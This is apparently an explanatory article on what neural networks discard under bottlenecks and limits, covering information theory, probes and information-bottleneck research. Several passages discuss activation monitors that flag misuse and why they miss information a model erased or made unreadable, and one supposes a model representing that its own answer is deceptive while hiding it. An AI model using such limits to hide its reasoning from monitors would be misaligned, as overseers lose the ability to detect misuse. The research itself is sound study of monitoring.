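# What neural networks discard under bottlenecks, sparsity and compute limits, and whether activation monitors can recover it

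## What does it mean for a network to discard information?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. Much of the input's detail stops mattering along the way. A lion classifier, for example, only has to output yes or no, whatever the grass looks like. The network has discarded the grass's appearance if two photographs that differ only in their grass produce the same numbers at some layer, because nothing computed from those numbers can depend on the difference.

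Every network can hold only a limited amount of information, and engineers often add further limits to make networks cheaper or easier to understand. The lost information matters for accuracy. More recently, it has also come to matter for safety, because AI companies have begun to monitor language models' activations for signs of misuse, and these monitors can find only information the model has kept.

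An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. A layer's activations for all inputs make up a *representation*, which is a code for inputs as Morse is a code for letters. A *feature* is a property of the input that the representation may encode, such as an object's colour or the language of a text.

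In many modern networks, a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write such a layer as x ↦ x + r(x), where r(x) is the layer's own contribution. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also work this way, and their running total is called the *residual stream*. Adding helps early information survive but doesn't guarantee that it will, since r(x) can cancel part of x.

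### Counting in bits

Claude Shannon's theory of communication supplies the unit. Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, defines the information in an event of probability p as −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit and a roll of a fair die yields log₂ 6, or about 2.58. The *entropy* H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is the average of this over its possible values, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known. *Mutual information* is the difference:

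I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Suppose the input is the roll of a fair die and a layer keeps only whether the number is odd or even. The roll has log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of uncertainty. Knowing the layer's output leaves three equally likely numbers, so log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits remain. The mutual information between the roll and the layer is therefore exactly 1 bit, and the layer has discarded the other 1.58 bits.

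How much the loss matters depends on the question, so the total alone does not measure it. The layer keeps everything needed to tell whether the roll was even. Determining whether it was a six takes 0.65 bits on average. An odd number rules out a six and an even number raises its chance to a third, so the layer retains only 0.19 of those bits.

### What a later layer cannot get back

Take a chain in which layer 1 computes its activation L₁ from the input X, and layer 2 computes L₂ from L₁ alone. The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that

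I(X;L₂) ≤ I(X;L₁)

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) proves the inequality by writing the information that the two layers together hold about X in two ways, I(X;L₁) + I(X;L₂|L₁) = I(X;L₂) + I(X;L₁|L₂). The term I(X;L₂|L₁) is zero because L₂ depends on X only through L₁, and I(X;L₁|L₂) cannot be negative. Therefore I(X;L₂) ≤ I(X;L₁), with equality only when L₁ has no information about X that L₂ lacks.

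No method that reads only layer 2 can recover information that layer 2 has lost, however sophisticated the method or however long it runs. Layer 1 may still hold that information, and the input does. The same is true of any single property of the input, such as whether it contains a lion. Savannah photographs usually contain grass, so guessing "grass" every time will usually be right, but the guess is the same for every photograph and carries no information about any particular one.

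In a transformer, the inequality applies to everything a layer passes forward, taken together, and not to each token's activation separately. A token's activation draws on the activations of earlier tokens in the layer below, so it can hold more information about those tokens than the same position held one layer earlier. A monitor that reads only the last token may well detect information at layer 20 that was missing from that position at layer 10.

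In strict terms, a network may lose almost nothing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues this for BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into one vector per word. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so two sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors. If they never do, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, which therefore hold exactly as much information about, say, parts of speech as the sentence itself. The argument deliberately ignores the finite precision of computer arithmetic. It also ignores how hard the information is to extract. If two inputs differ only in the ninth decimal place of an activation, the difference is fully preserved in Shannon's sense but useless to almost any practical reader. A useful account of loss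 has to cover information that is too hard to extract as well as information that has been erased.

### Erased, unreadable and unused

Suppose the input is two independent fair coin tosses, a and b, each written as 0 or 1, so it carries 2 bits. A layer that stores only a has the same activation whether b is 0 or 1, so the mutual information between the layer and b is zero. The layer has *erased* b, and a monitor that reads only this layer can't predict b better than chance.

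Now let the layer store a together with a XOR b, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree.

| a | b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four inputs has its own code, so the layer holds the full 2 bits. Yet a linear regression that predicts b from a weighted sum of the two stored numbers, a and a XOR b, explains 0% of the variance. Whether a is 0 or 1, b is 1 half the time, and the same holds whether a XOR b is 0 or 1. Neither stored number is correlated with b, so the best weights are zero and the regression always predicts ½. This makes b *unreadable* to a linear reader, even though the layer holds all of it. A reader that can multiply gets b exactly, using b = a + c − 2ac, where c is a XOR b.

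The linear regression scores zero in both cases, so a failed reading cannot by itself show whether the information was erased or is present but unreadable. Researchers have often assumed that it can. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) quotes earlier researchers who took low accuracy as a sign that a hidden state did not represent the information at all.

A network can also store a and b side by side but compute its output from a alone. Any linear reader can then recover b, but b is *unused*, meaning that changing it never changes the output. Belinkov stresses that this is easy to miss, because successful reading shows only a correlation between activations and a property. He describes an experiment he co-authored that trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Readers could still predict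 the property from the models' representations. Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires altering the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

### Information relative to a reader

Since "unreadable" always means unreadable *to someone*, it needs a measure that names the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Fix a class V of permitted readers, for instance all linear ones. Each reader turns an activation Z into a forecast, a probability for every possible value of the property Y. The class must also let a reader ignore Z. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, that any reader in V can achieve with access to Z, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can achieve without. The *usable information*, or V-information, is

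I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals the variance that the regression explains, up to a constant factor. In the two-bit example, if V contains only logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, the surprise about b is 1 bit with or without the activation, which stores a and a XOR b. The usable information is therefore zero. If the readers also receive the product of the two stored numbers as an input, the usable information becomes 1 bit.

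Usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computation can learn as much from the ciphertext as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. A layer that undid the XOR would have the same effect as decryption.

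Trained networks seem to greatly change how easily a linear classifier can read information, even when the amount of information does not change to match. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image network, to predict which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. The error fell from 99% on the input pixels to 31% at the last residual block, although information about the category cannot increase from one layer to the next. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) concluded that the later layers of a 24-layer speech model retained information about the spoken word in a nonlinear form. A linear reader's estimate of this information peaked in the middle layers and then declined, but the estimates were higher when they retrained the rest of the network to act as the reader.

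### Probes and activation monitors

The standard tool for reading information from a network's activations is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from those activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues show that any probe's performance gives only a lower bound on mutual information, since a better probe might find more, so they recommend using the best probe available. But Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov recounts, trained probes on randomly assigned labels and found that nonlinear probes tended to do well on those too. This suggests that some of their success on real labels came from memorising and not from the representation. The two sides are partly answering different questions.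 Testing whether a layer has erased information requires the strongest probe one can train, with a check against memorising. A weaker probe is better for testing whether the information is in an easily usable form.

An *activation monitor* is a probe, or another method of reading activations, that runs while a model is in use and flags behaviour or content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors meant to detect when users ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. The paper reports that its findings informed a deployment to users. The monitor takes one vector per token from a middle layer of the model and combines the vectors into a single score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing to generate. The monitor adds little computation because the model has to compute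 the activations anyway.

The simplest activation monitor scores each token with a weighted sum and averages the scores over the prompt. Averaging can lose information that the model itself has kept, because a short harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the average, so the monitor can miss it. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried keeping the highest-scoring tokens instead.

Safety researchers are mostly interested in information that a model represents but doesn't use, or uses without revealing. For example, a model might represent that a request is malicious, or that its own answer is deceptive, and write text that shows neither. If a layer has erased this information, no monitor at that layer can recover it, so the monitor would have to read an earlier layer or the input. If the information is still there but a linear probe can't read it, a stronger probe might. Access to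 the original activations may also matter less than one would expect. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors could predict a model's behaviour almost as well from a replay of the conversation in altered form, with a small but consistent advantage for the original run.

### Where the limits come from

A narrow layer is the most obvious cause of loss. If its input varies in more independent directions than the layer has outputs, a linear map must discard some of them. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested this on nine image networks by using a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output. The decoder recovered a smaller share of the variance when the number of directions in which the patches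 actually varied was larger relative to the layer's width. When the width exceeded that number, recovery was close to complete at any depth. This is some evidence that the amount of loss can be predicted. But features with large variance count for more in this measure, so a faint feature could disappear with little effect on the score. The score is also only a lower bound on how much can be recovered, and wider decoders recovered more.

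Activation functions lose information as well. The common ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so −1 and −5 produce the same output. Noise removes more information. If it flips a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 one time in ten, the received bit carries only 0.53 bits of information about the original.

Low numerical precision merges nearby values, but storage capacity is rarely the problem. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so one activation could in theory hold a passage of about 4,200 tokens. What a network keeps depends far more on what training rewards than on how many bits its activations can store.

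Training can also penalize a network for the resources it uses. A *sparsity penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows with the number or size of nonzero activations or weights. It pushes activations towards zero, where different inputs start to look alike, or removes connections that would have carried a feature forward. A *compute penalty* grows with the number of steps, layers or tokens that a network uses. A network that drops tokens may erase their content, while one that stops a few layers early may keep all the information but never make it readable, like a network with no layer left to undo the XOR. The information bottleneck objective penalizes mutual information itself, in proportion to the number of bits that the representation keeps about the input.

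## Which information would an optimal bottleneck drop?

Choosing which bits to keep in a representation of limited size requires some measure of what matters. In rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, the engineer has to supply this measure as a function that scores how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that engineers rarely know the right function. For speech, it would depend on how human hearing works and even on which sounds the listener heard early in life.

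"The Information Bottleneck Method" proposes choosing a second variable Y to predict from the input X, and counting information in X as relevant only if it helps to predict Y. Suppose X is a recording of speech. The pitch of the voice matters a great deal if Y is the speaker's identity, but hardly matters if Y is the transcript. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so choosing it as Y allows drastic compression without losing any words.

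### The objective and its trade-off

Let T be a compressed code for X, such as the activations of one layer. An encoder p(t|x) gives the probability that input x receives code t. The encoder sees only X, never Y. The *information bottleneck* is the encoder that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The objective penalizes information the code keeps about the input, I(X;T), and rewards information it keeps about Y, I(T;Y), with β as the weight on the reward. Storing one more bit about X therefore improves the objective only if it adds more than 1/β bits about Y. At β = 3, for instance, it has to add more than a third of a bit.

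At β = 0, the objective I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) reduces to I(X;T), and the best code is the same for every input. Such a code remains optimal up to β = 1. By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y). This bound is never negative when β ≤ 1, and a code that is the same for every input achieves zero. As β grows without limit, the I(X;T) term becomes negligible and the code approaches one that keeps all the information X contains about Y.

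A curve between these limits shows the most information about Y that a code can hold for each amount of information it holds about X. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the most informative bits come first. Each β corresponds to the point where the slope is 1/β. A small β gives a point at the bottom left, where the code compresses X heavily and predicts Y poorly. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) describes how the code holds more information about both X and Y as β increases.

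Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra surprise from forecasting Y with p(y|t) when the true probabilities are p(y|x). An input therefore tends to receive codes whose forecast of Y is close to its own. The formula depends on the input only through its forecast p(y|x), so two inputs with the same forecast get the same code at every β. An optimal bottleneck therefore always drops differences that don't change the forecast of Y. As β falls, it also merges inputs with similar forecasts.

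The formula defines the encoder only implicitly, because p(y|t) depends on the encoder. For small discrete problems, we can start with a guess and alternately recompute p(y|t) and the encoder until they are consistent. We can predict exactly what a bottleneck drops only in cases we can solve on paper.

### The Gaussian case

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the problem for jointly Gaussian vectors X and Y. Let Σₓ be the covariance matrix of X, and let Σₓ|ᵧ be the covariance of X that remains once Y is known. The best code is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise, and the left eigenvectors of Σₓ|ᵧ Σₓ⁻¹ give the directions along which to measure X.

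Along these directions X splits into independent components. Each has an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the component's variance that remains after one learns Y. Y determines the component if λ = 0 and contains no information about it if λ = 1. Because the components are independent, the objective is a sum with one term per component, and one can minimise each term separately.

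Suppose the code stores a component multiplied by some weight, plus noise of variance 1. Let s be the variance of the weighted component. The stored number has variance 1 + s overall, 1 + λs for someone who knows Y, and 1 for someone who knows X. The mutual information between Gaussian variables is half the logarithm of the ratio of such variances, so

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + s)

I(T;Y) = ½ log₂(1 + s) − ½ log₂(1 + λs)

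Putting these into the objective and differentiating with respect to s gives, up to a positive factor,

1 − β(1 − λ) + λs

If β is at most 1/(1 − λ), this is positive for every s above zero. Storing any of the component makes the objective worse, so the best s is zero. If β is larger than 1/(1 − λ), the derivative starts out negative, and the objective is lowest at

s = (β(1 − λ) − 1)/λ

When a bottleneck begins to encode a component, it gains 1 − λ bits about Y for each bit it keeps about X. This improves the objective only if 1 − λ exceeds 1/β, so β must exceed the threshold 1/(1 − λ).

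The table shows an example with three components, λ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, at β = 3. The last column gives the share of each component's variance, s/(1 + s), that the best possible reader could recover from the code.

| λ | Variance that Y explains | Threshold for β | Bits about Y available | Bits about Y kept | Variance recoverable from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 87.5% |
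| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |

The code uses 1.5 bits on the λ = 0.2 component and half a bit on the λ = 0.5 component. It drops the λ = 0.9 component entirely, even though that component helps predict Y. Because its weight is zero, the component is erased from the code, not just hard to read. Raising β to 20 would include it, but it would then add 0.54 bits about X to the code and only 0.04 bits about Y.

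Noise obscures half of the λ = 0.5 component. In a Gaussian problem, no probe can outperform the best linear probe, so a more powerful one could not recover that half.

A component's variance does not affect whether an optimal bottleneck keeps it. Multiplying a component by 1,000 raises its variance a millionfold, but the variance that remains after one learns Y rises by the same factor. Its λ and threshold therefore stay the same, and the best code uses a weight 1,000 times smaller. Suppose X is a chest X-ray and Y is the diagnosis. The exposure setting might account for most of the variation between images, yet an optimal bottleneck would drop it if it carried no information about the diagnosis, and might keep a faint shadow that did. Principal component analysis, a common way to compress data, would do the opposite, because it keeps the directions with the largest variance. If a property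 that a monitor looks for is unrelated to Y, an optimal bottleneck does not preserve it, however conspicuous it is in the input.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method for relating two sets of variables, finds the same directions but uses a significance test to choose how many components to keep. In the bottleneck, β sets both the number of components and the weight of each. As β rises, components enter one at a time, and each starts at zero weight and grows, so the number of components jumps while the amount of information changes smoothly. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) also gives an exact solution for related objectives that replace mutual information with other measures of dependence.

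### Thresholds in other data

Chechik and colleagues expected similar transitions in data that are not Gaussian. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied the lowest threshold, β₀. Below β₀, the best code is empty and a network trained on the objective learns nothing. They showed that β₀ is 1 divided by the steepest slope of the trade-off curve. For Gaussian data, that slope is 1 − λ for the smallest λ, so β₀ matches the Gaussian threshold, 1/(1 − λ).

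For general data, they traced β₀ to what they call the *conspicuous subset* of the examples. A group of examples lowers the threshold if it makes up a large part of the data and its labels are nearly certain but uncommon in the data overall. A dataset of mostly ambiguous pictures could therefore become learnable at a fairly low β if it contained a sizeable group of unmistakable pictures from an uncommon class. The information that distinguishes that group should be the last to disappear as compression tightens.

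Wu and colleagues also hypothesized that a dataset can have several thresholds with plateaus between them. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), a thesis that includes a longer version of this work, compares the thresholds to phase transitions in physics, where key quantities change abruptly. If the hypothesis is right, a network would lose information in steps as compression gradually increased, and someone who tested it at only a few compression settings could miss the point where it lost a distinction.

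### A bottleneck that a network can learn

For photographs or text, nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, and computing mutual information exactly is impractical. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both terms of the objective with bounds that can be optimised by training a neural network with gradient descent.

The encoder network takes an input and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The code is t = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise drawn from a standard Gaussian. This noise limits how much information the code carries about the input. If two inputs have means that are close together relative to σ, their codes overlap and no decoder can reliably tell the inputs apart.

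A second network, the decoder, takes t as input and assigns each label a probability q(y|t). Its loss is −log q(y|t) for the correct label, the usual loss for training classifiers. Reducing this loss raises a lower bound on I(T;Y).

The last ingredient is a penalty for storing information. It is the divergence between the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for an input and a fixed reference Gaussian r(t), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An encoder that outputs the reference for every input pays nothing, and its code carries no information. A single number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 costs about 5.5 bits. Averaged over inputs, the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T). The full loss, averaged over the training examples, is

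−log q(y|t) + β D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)]

In this formula β multiplies the compression term, whereas Tishby and colleagues put it on the prediction term. A large β therefore means heavy compression here, and each version of β is the reciprocal of the other. The λ = 0.9 component, which needed a β above 10 in the original objective, needs a β below 0.1 here. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out the swap, but later papers have not settled on one convention. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), for example, writes the variational loss with β on the prediction term. A claim that some feature disappears "at high β" therefore can't be interpreted without checking which formula it uses.

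### What learned bottlenecks dropped

Alemi and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With a code of 256 numbers and β = 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. The networks did best when the penalty was between about 10 and 100 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so even the best networks may have kept much more information than the label requires. But the penalty is only an upper bound on the information kept, so the true figure could be lower.

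When β exceeded about 0.01, the error rose sharply. By then the code held fewer than 3.3 bits, too few to represent all ten digits.

The researchers could plot what disappeared in a version of the network whose code had only two numbers. As β increased, the region that each image occupied grew until images of the same digit overlapped. At β = 0.1, the network still predicted the digit well, but its code had lost much of what distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another. At a still higher β, the regions for different digits also overlapped, and the code lost nearly all information about the class. The theory predicts this order, in which irrelevant detail is lost first.

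Engineers can also use the penalty to remove information on purpose. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The concept layer often carries information about the input beyond the concepts it is labelled with, which makes the model's explanations misleading. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the mutual information between the input and the concept layer, and reports that less of this extra information leaks through.

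Accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. On a dataset of bird photographs, both versions of the penalty raised class accuracy in all seven models tested, in one case from 70.8% to 72.7%. Results on a dataset of animals were mixed, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across datasets. One version of the penalty lowered class accuracy on the animal dataset in four of the seven models and concept accuracy in all seven. The penalty seems to have removed some useful information along with the leak.

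### When the input fixes the label

Each MNIST image has one correct label, so Y is a deterministic function of X. The same is true of many classification problems, and of any training set in which no input appears twice. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that the bottleneck has three awkward properties in such cases. They too put β on the compression term, maximising I(T;Y) − β I(X;T).

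First, β no longer gives gradual control over how much the code stores. A code can gain one bit about the label for every bit it stores about the input, until it holds all H(Y) bits of the label. Further bits about the input add nothing about the label. The trade-off curve therefore rises with slope 1 to a corner, then stays flat. For every β between 0 and 1, the best code sits at that corner and stores only the label. Above 1, the best code is empty. In the die-roll example, with "odd or even" as the label, the optimal code stores exactly that one bit at both β = 0.01 and β = 0.99.

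Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed squaring the compression term, so that the objective becomes

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)²

Each further bit now adds a larger penalty than the one before. On the sloping part of the curve, a code with r bits scores r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β). For the die, the best code keeps half a bit when β = 1 and a quarter of a bit when β = 2, so β again controls the amount of compression.

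They tested both objectives on MNIST with a noisy layer of two units. The original objective produced only three kinds of code as they varied β: one that kept about 11.5 bits, one with a tight cluster for each of the ten digits, and one with everything in a single cluster. The squared objective also produced intermediate codes, going from ten clusters at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

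In both this experiment and that of Alemi and colleagues, the theory correctly predicted the sequence of events but not the values of β at which they occurred. That is a reason for caution in using it to forecast losses in real networks. For the original objective, the collapse to a single cluster should happen at β = 1. It happened at about 0.45, which Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute to practical details such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating mutual information. The 256-number network of Alemi and colleagues, which used a looser bound, began to lose the digits at around 0.01.

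The second problem is the most relevant to which information is lost. When the label is deterministic, many different codes are equally good, and some are uninteresting. If a code can keep only half a bit about a die roll, one optimal choice is to report "odd" or "even" on a random half of the rolls and a blank on the rest. This drops the answer at random instead of giving a simpler description of the roll.

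Squaring the compression term changes only how many bits survive, so it does not determine which information is dropped. In the MNIST run with three clusters, one held the digit 1, another held the 7, and the third held the other eight digits. Further runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The ten digits are about equally common, so any grouping into sets of eight, one and one scores about the same. The theory could therefore predict how many bits the network would lose but not which digits it would confuse.

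The deterministic information bottleneck, a variant that penalizes the entropy H(T) of the code instead of I(X;T), rules out the random blanks. But Kolchinsky and colleagues show that it doesn't favor sensible groupings. If the classes are equally common, merging border collies with teapots scores the same as merging them with golden retrievers. To favor one merge over the other, the objective would need a measure of similarity between classes, which is close to the distortion function that Tishby and colleagues set out to avoid.

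Their remaining caveat concerns networks with many layers. If a network classifies every example correctly, its last layer must contain all the information about the label, and by the data processing inequality so must every earlier layer. Later layers may therefore hold less information about the input than earlier ones, but not less about the label. This conflicts with a 2017 proposal by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby that successive layers give up some information about the label to compress the input further. The argument does not settle whether ordinary training compresses the input at all.

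All three problems persist in a weaker form when labels are almost deterministic. They do not fully apply to tasks where Y is really uncertain, such as classifying images on which human labellers disagree.

### Charging each input variable separately

The arbitrary solutions arise because the bottleneck comes after the network has processed the whole input. The network can work out the label first and then blur it, and the blurred label says little about which parts of the input mattered. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, moved the bottleneck to the start. They split the input into variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and give each its own noisy encoder, which produces a code Tᵢ from Xᵢ alone. Only then does a network combine the codes to predict Y. The loss is

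β Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) − I(T₁, T₂, …;Y)

Each variable is now penalized separately for the information its code keeps. Murphy and Bassett start training with a tiny β, so that the network can learn the full relationship, then raise β gradually while recording how much information each code still holds. This shows the order in which the network drops the variables.

They first tried this on a logic circuit that turns ten binary inputs into one binary output through AND, OR and XOR gates. They gave the method only the inputs and outputs, not the wiring. The method dropped inputs 4 and 5 first. At a higher β the network used only five inputs (3, 6, 8, 9 and 10), and eventually it used only input 3, which passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output. To check this, the researchers computed how much every possible subset of the inputs reveals about the output. Each subset the method had chosen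 was the most informative of its size.

Inputs 6, 8, 9 and 10 all pass through the same XOR gate, but the network did not compress them equally. With two fair coin tosses, as in the earlier example, neither toss alone is informative about their XOR, so a bottleneck would have no reason to keep only one. In this circuit, the other signal entering the gate is usually 1, so input 10 is informative by itself. How long the network keeps a variable thus depends on how informative it is given everything else the network still holds.

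The method also works on larger problems. Murphy and Bassett used it to predict which particles in a simulated glass were about to shift, from 100 measurements of the particle density around them. The network could drop most of the measurements and lose only a few percentage points of accuracy. In slowly cooled glass, a single measurement gave nearly 85% accuracy. Rapidly cooled glass had no such simple approximation, and accuracy fell quickly as the network dropped measurements.

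The order in which a network loses information depends on how the input is divided. Murphy and Bassett trained a network to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. When horizontal and vertical position were separate inputs, the network lost the horizontal coordinate first, and the picture broke down into rectangular blocks. When position was measured along six slanted axes, the network came to rely on two of them, and the blocks became diamonds. When the input was not divided, as in an ordinary bottleneck, the colours simply degraded. The training also relies on the same kind of bounds that Alemi and colleagues used, so the order it finds is not guaranteed to be optimal, although it was optimal in the circuit.

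## Does ordinary training make a network forget its input?

The objectives in the previous section penalize a network for storing information. Most networks instead train on a loss that measures only their errors. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that these networks compress their inputs anyway. They described the layers as successive summaries of the input, and proposed that training brings each layer close to the best trade-off between compression and prediction. If they were right, bottleneck theory would apply to almost every trained network and could help predict which details an activation monitor would no longer find.

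### Fitting, then compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea on a problem small enough to enumerate every input. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, and the label was yes or no. The digits stood for points on a sphere, and rotating the sphere did not affect the label. Patterns that can be rotated into one another form a group, and there are 64 groups. A layer has to record only the group, which takes at most 6 of the input's 12 bits.

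Their networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each neuron applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded each layer's activation as a list of the bins its neurons' outputs fell into. They then computed mutual information from how often each list occurred with each input and label.

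They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and plotted each layer as a point on the *information plane*, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. During the *fitting phase*, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. The measured information about the input then fell over thousands of epochs, the *compression phase*. The layers ended up very close to the optimal trade-off curve.

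Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in training. A network updates its weights after each small batch of examples. Early in training, the updates from different batches mostly pushed the weights in the same direction. After about 350 epochs, when the error was already small, the updates mostly pushed in different directions and the weights wandered almost at random. They argued that this wandering leaves as much uncertainty about the input as a low error allows.

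They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit (memorise their training examples and fail on new ones). But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a lot of information about the label, which complicates this explanation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which restates the two-phase analysis, offers only a suspicion that compression helps to avoid overfitting.

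### Why the measurement depends on the bins

Strictly speaking, these tanh networks could not have lost any information about their input. The activation T is a fixed function of the input X, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). As with BERT's word vectors, two different inputs almost never produce the same activation, so H(T) stays at the input's full 12 bits in every layer throughout training, even in a layer with two neurons. If the input varies continuously, the mutual information is infinite, because a real number can hold unlimited detail.

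Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the ups and downs in the earlier plots must come from the estimator. When they repeated the measurement on the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged to 12 bits. Large bins also limit how high the estimate can go. A layer of two neurons with 30 bins each has only 900 possible combinations, so its estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits.

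Binning can make a neuron appear to compress its input. Suppose two inputs give a neuron the values 0.3 and 0.4 before tanh. Its outputs are 0.29 and 0.38, which fall into different bins. Weights tend to grow during training. If they grow tenfold, the values before tanh become 3 and 4, and the outputs become 0.995 and 0.999. Both outputs are now in the top bin, which starts at 0.93, so the estimated information falls. But the outputs still differ, and a later layer could in principle tell them apart.

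### The ReLU dispute

Andrew Saxe and colleagues made a related objection in 2018. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Saxe's group repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 bins extending up to the largest activation during training. The two phases disappeared. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), information about the input seemed only to rise in the ReLU layers. It fell in the last layer, which used a sigmoid, another squashing function. This fits the single-neuron example, because when a ReLU neuron's values grow from 0.3 and 0.4 to 3 and 4, they move further apart.

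Saxe and colleagues also challenged the proposed cause and benefit of compression. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (Darlow and Storkey, 2020) summarises two of their results: the ReLU networks went through the same change from consistent to noisy weight updates without compressing, and a deep linear network generalised well without compressing.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still did not find both phases. Noshad and colleagues used another estimator on Saxe and colleagues' ReLU counterexample and found both phases. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) also reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits.

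The tanh networks in this dispute seemed to lose information, even though tanh always gives different inputs different outputs. ReLU can make different inputs identical because it sets all negative numbers to zero.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to the activations and found that compression does not require a squashing function. The amount of compression varied between activation functions and between random starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data.

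Bernhard Geiger's 2020 review, as summarized by Lorenzen and colleagues, covers six studies that found a compression phase, six that did not, and nine with mixed results, including one by Gabrié and colleagues. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the six negative studies, on infinitely wide networks. Counting studies cannot settle whether training causes compression, because they used different estimators and so measured different things.

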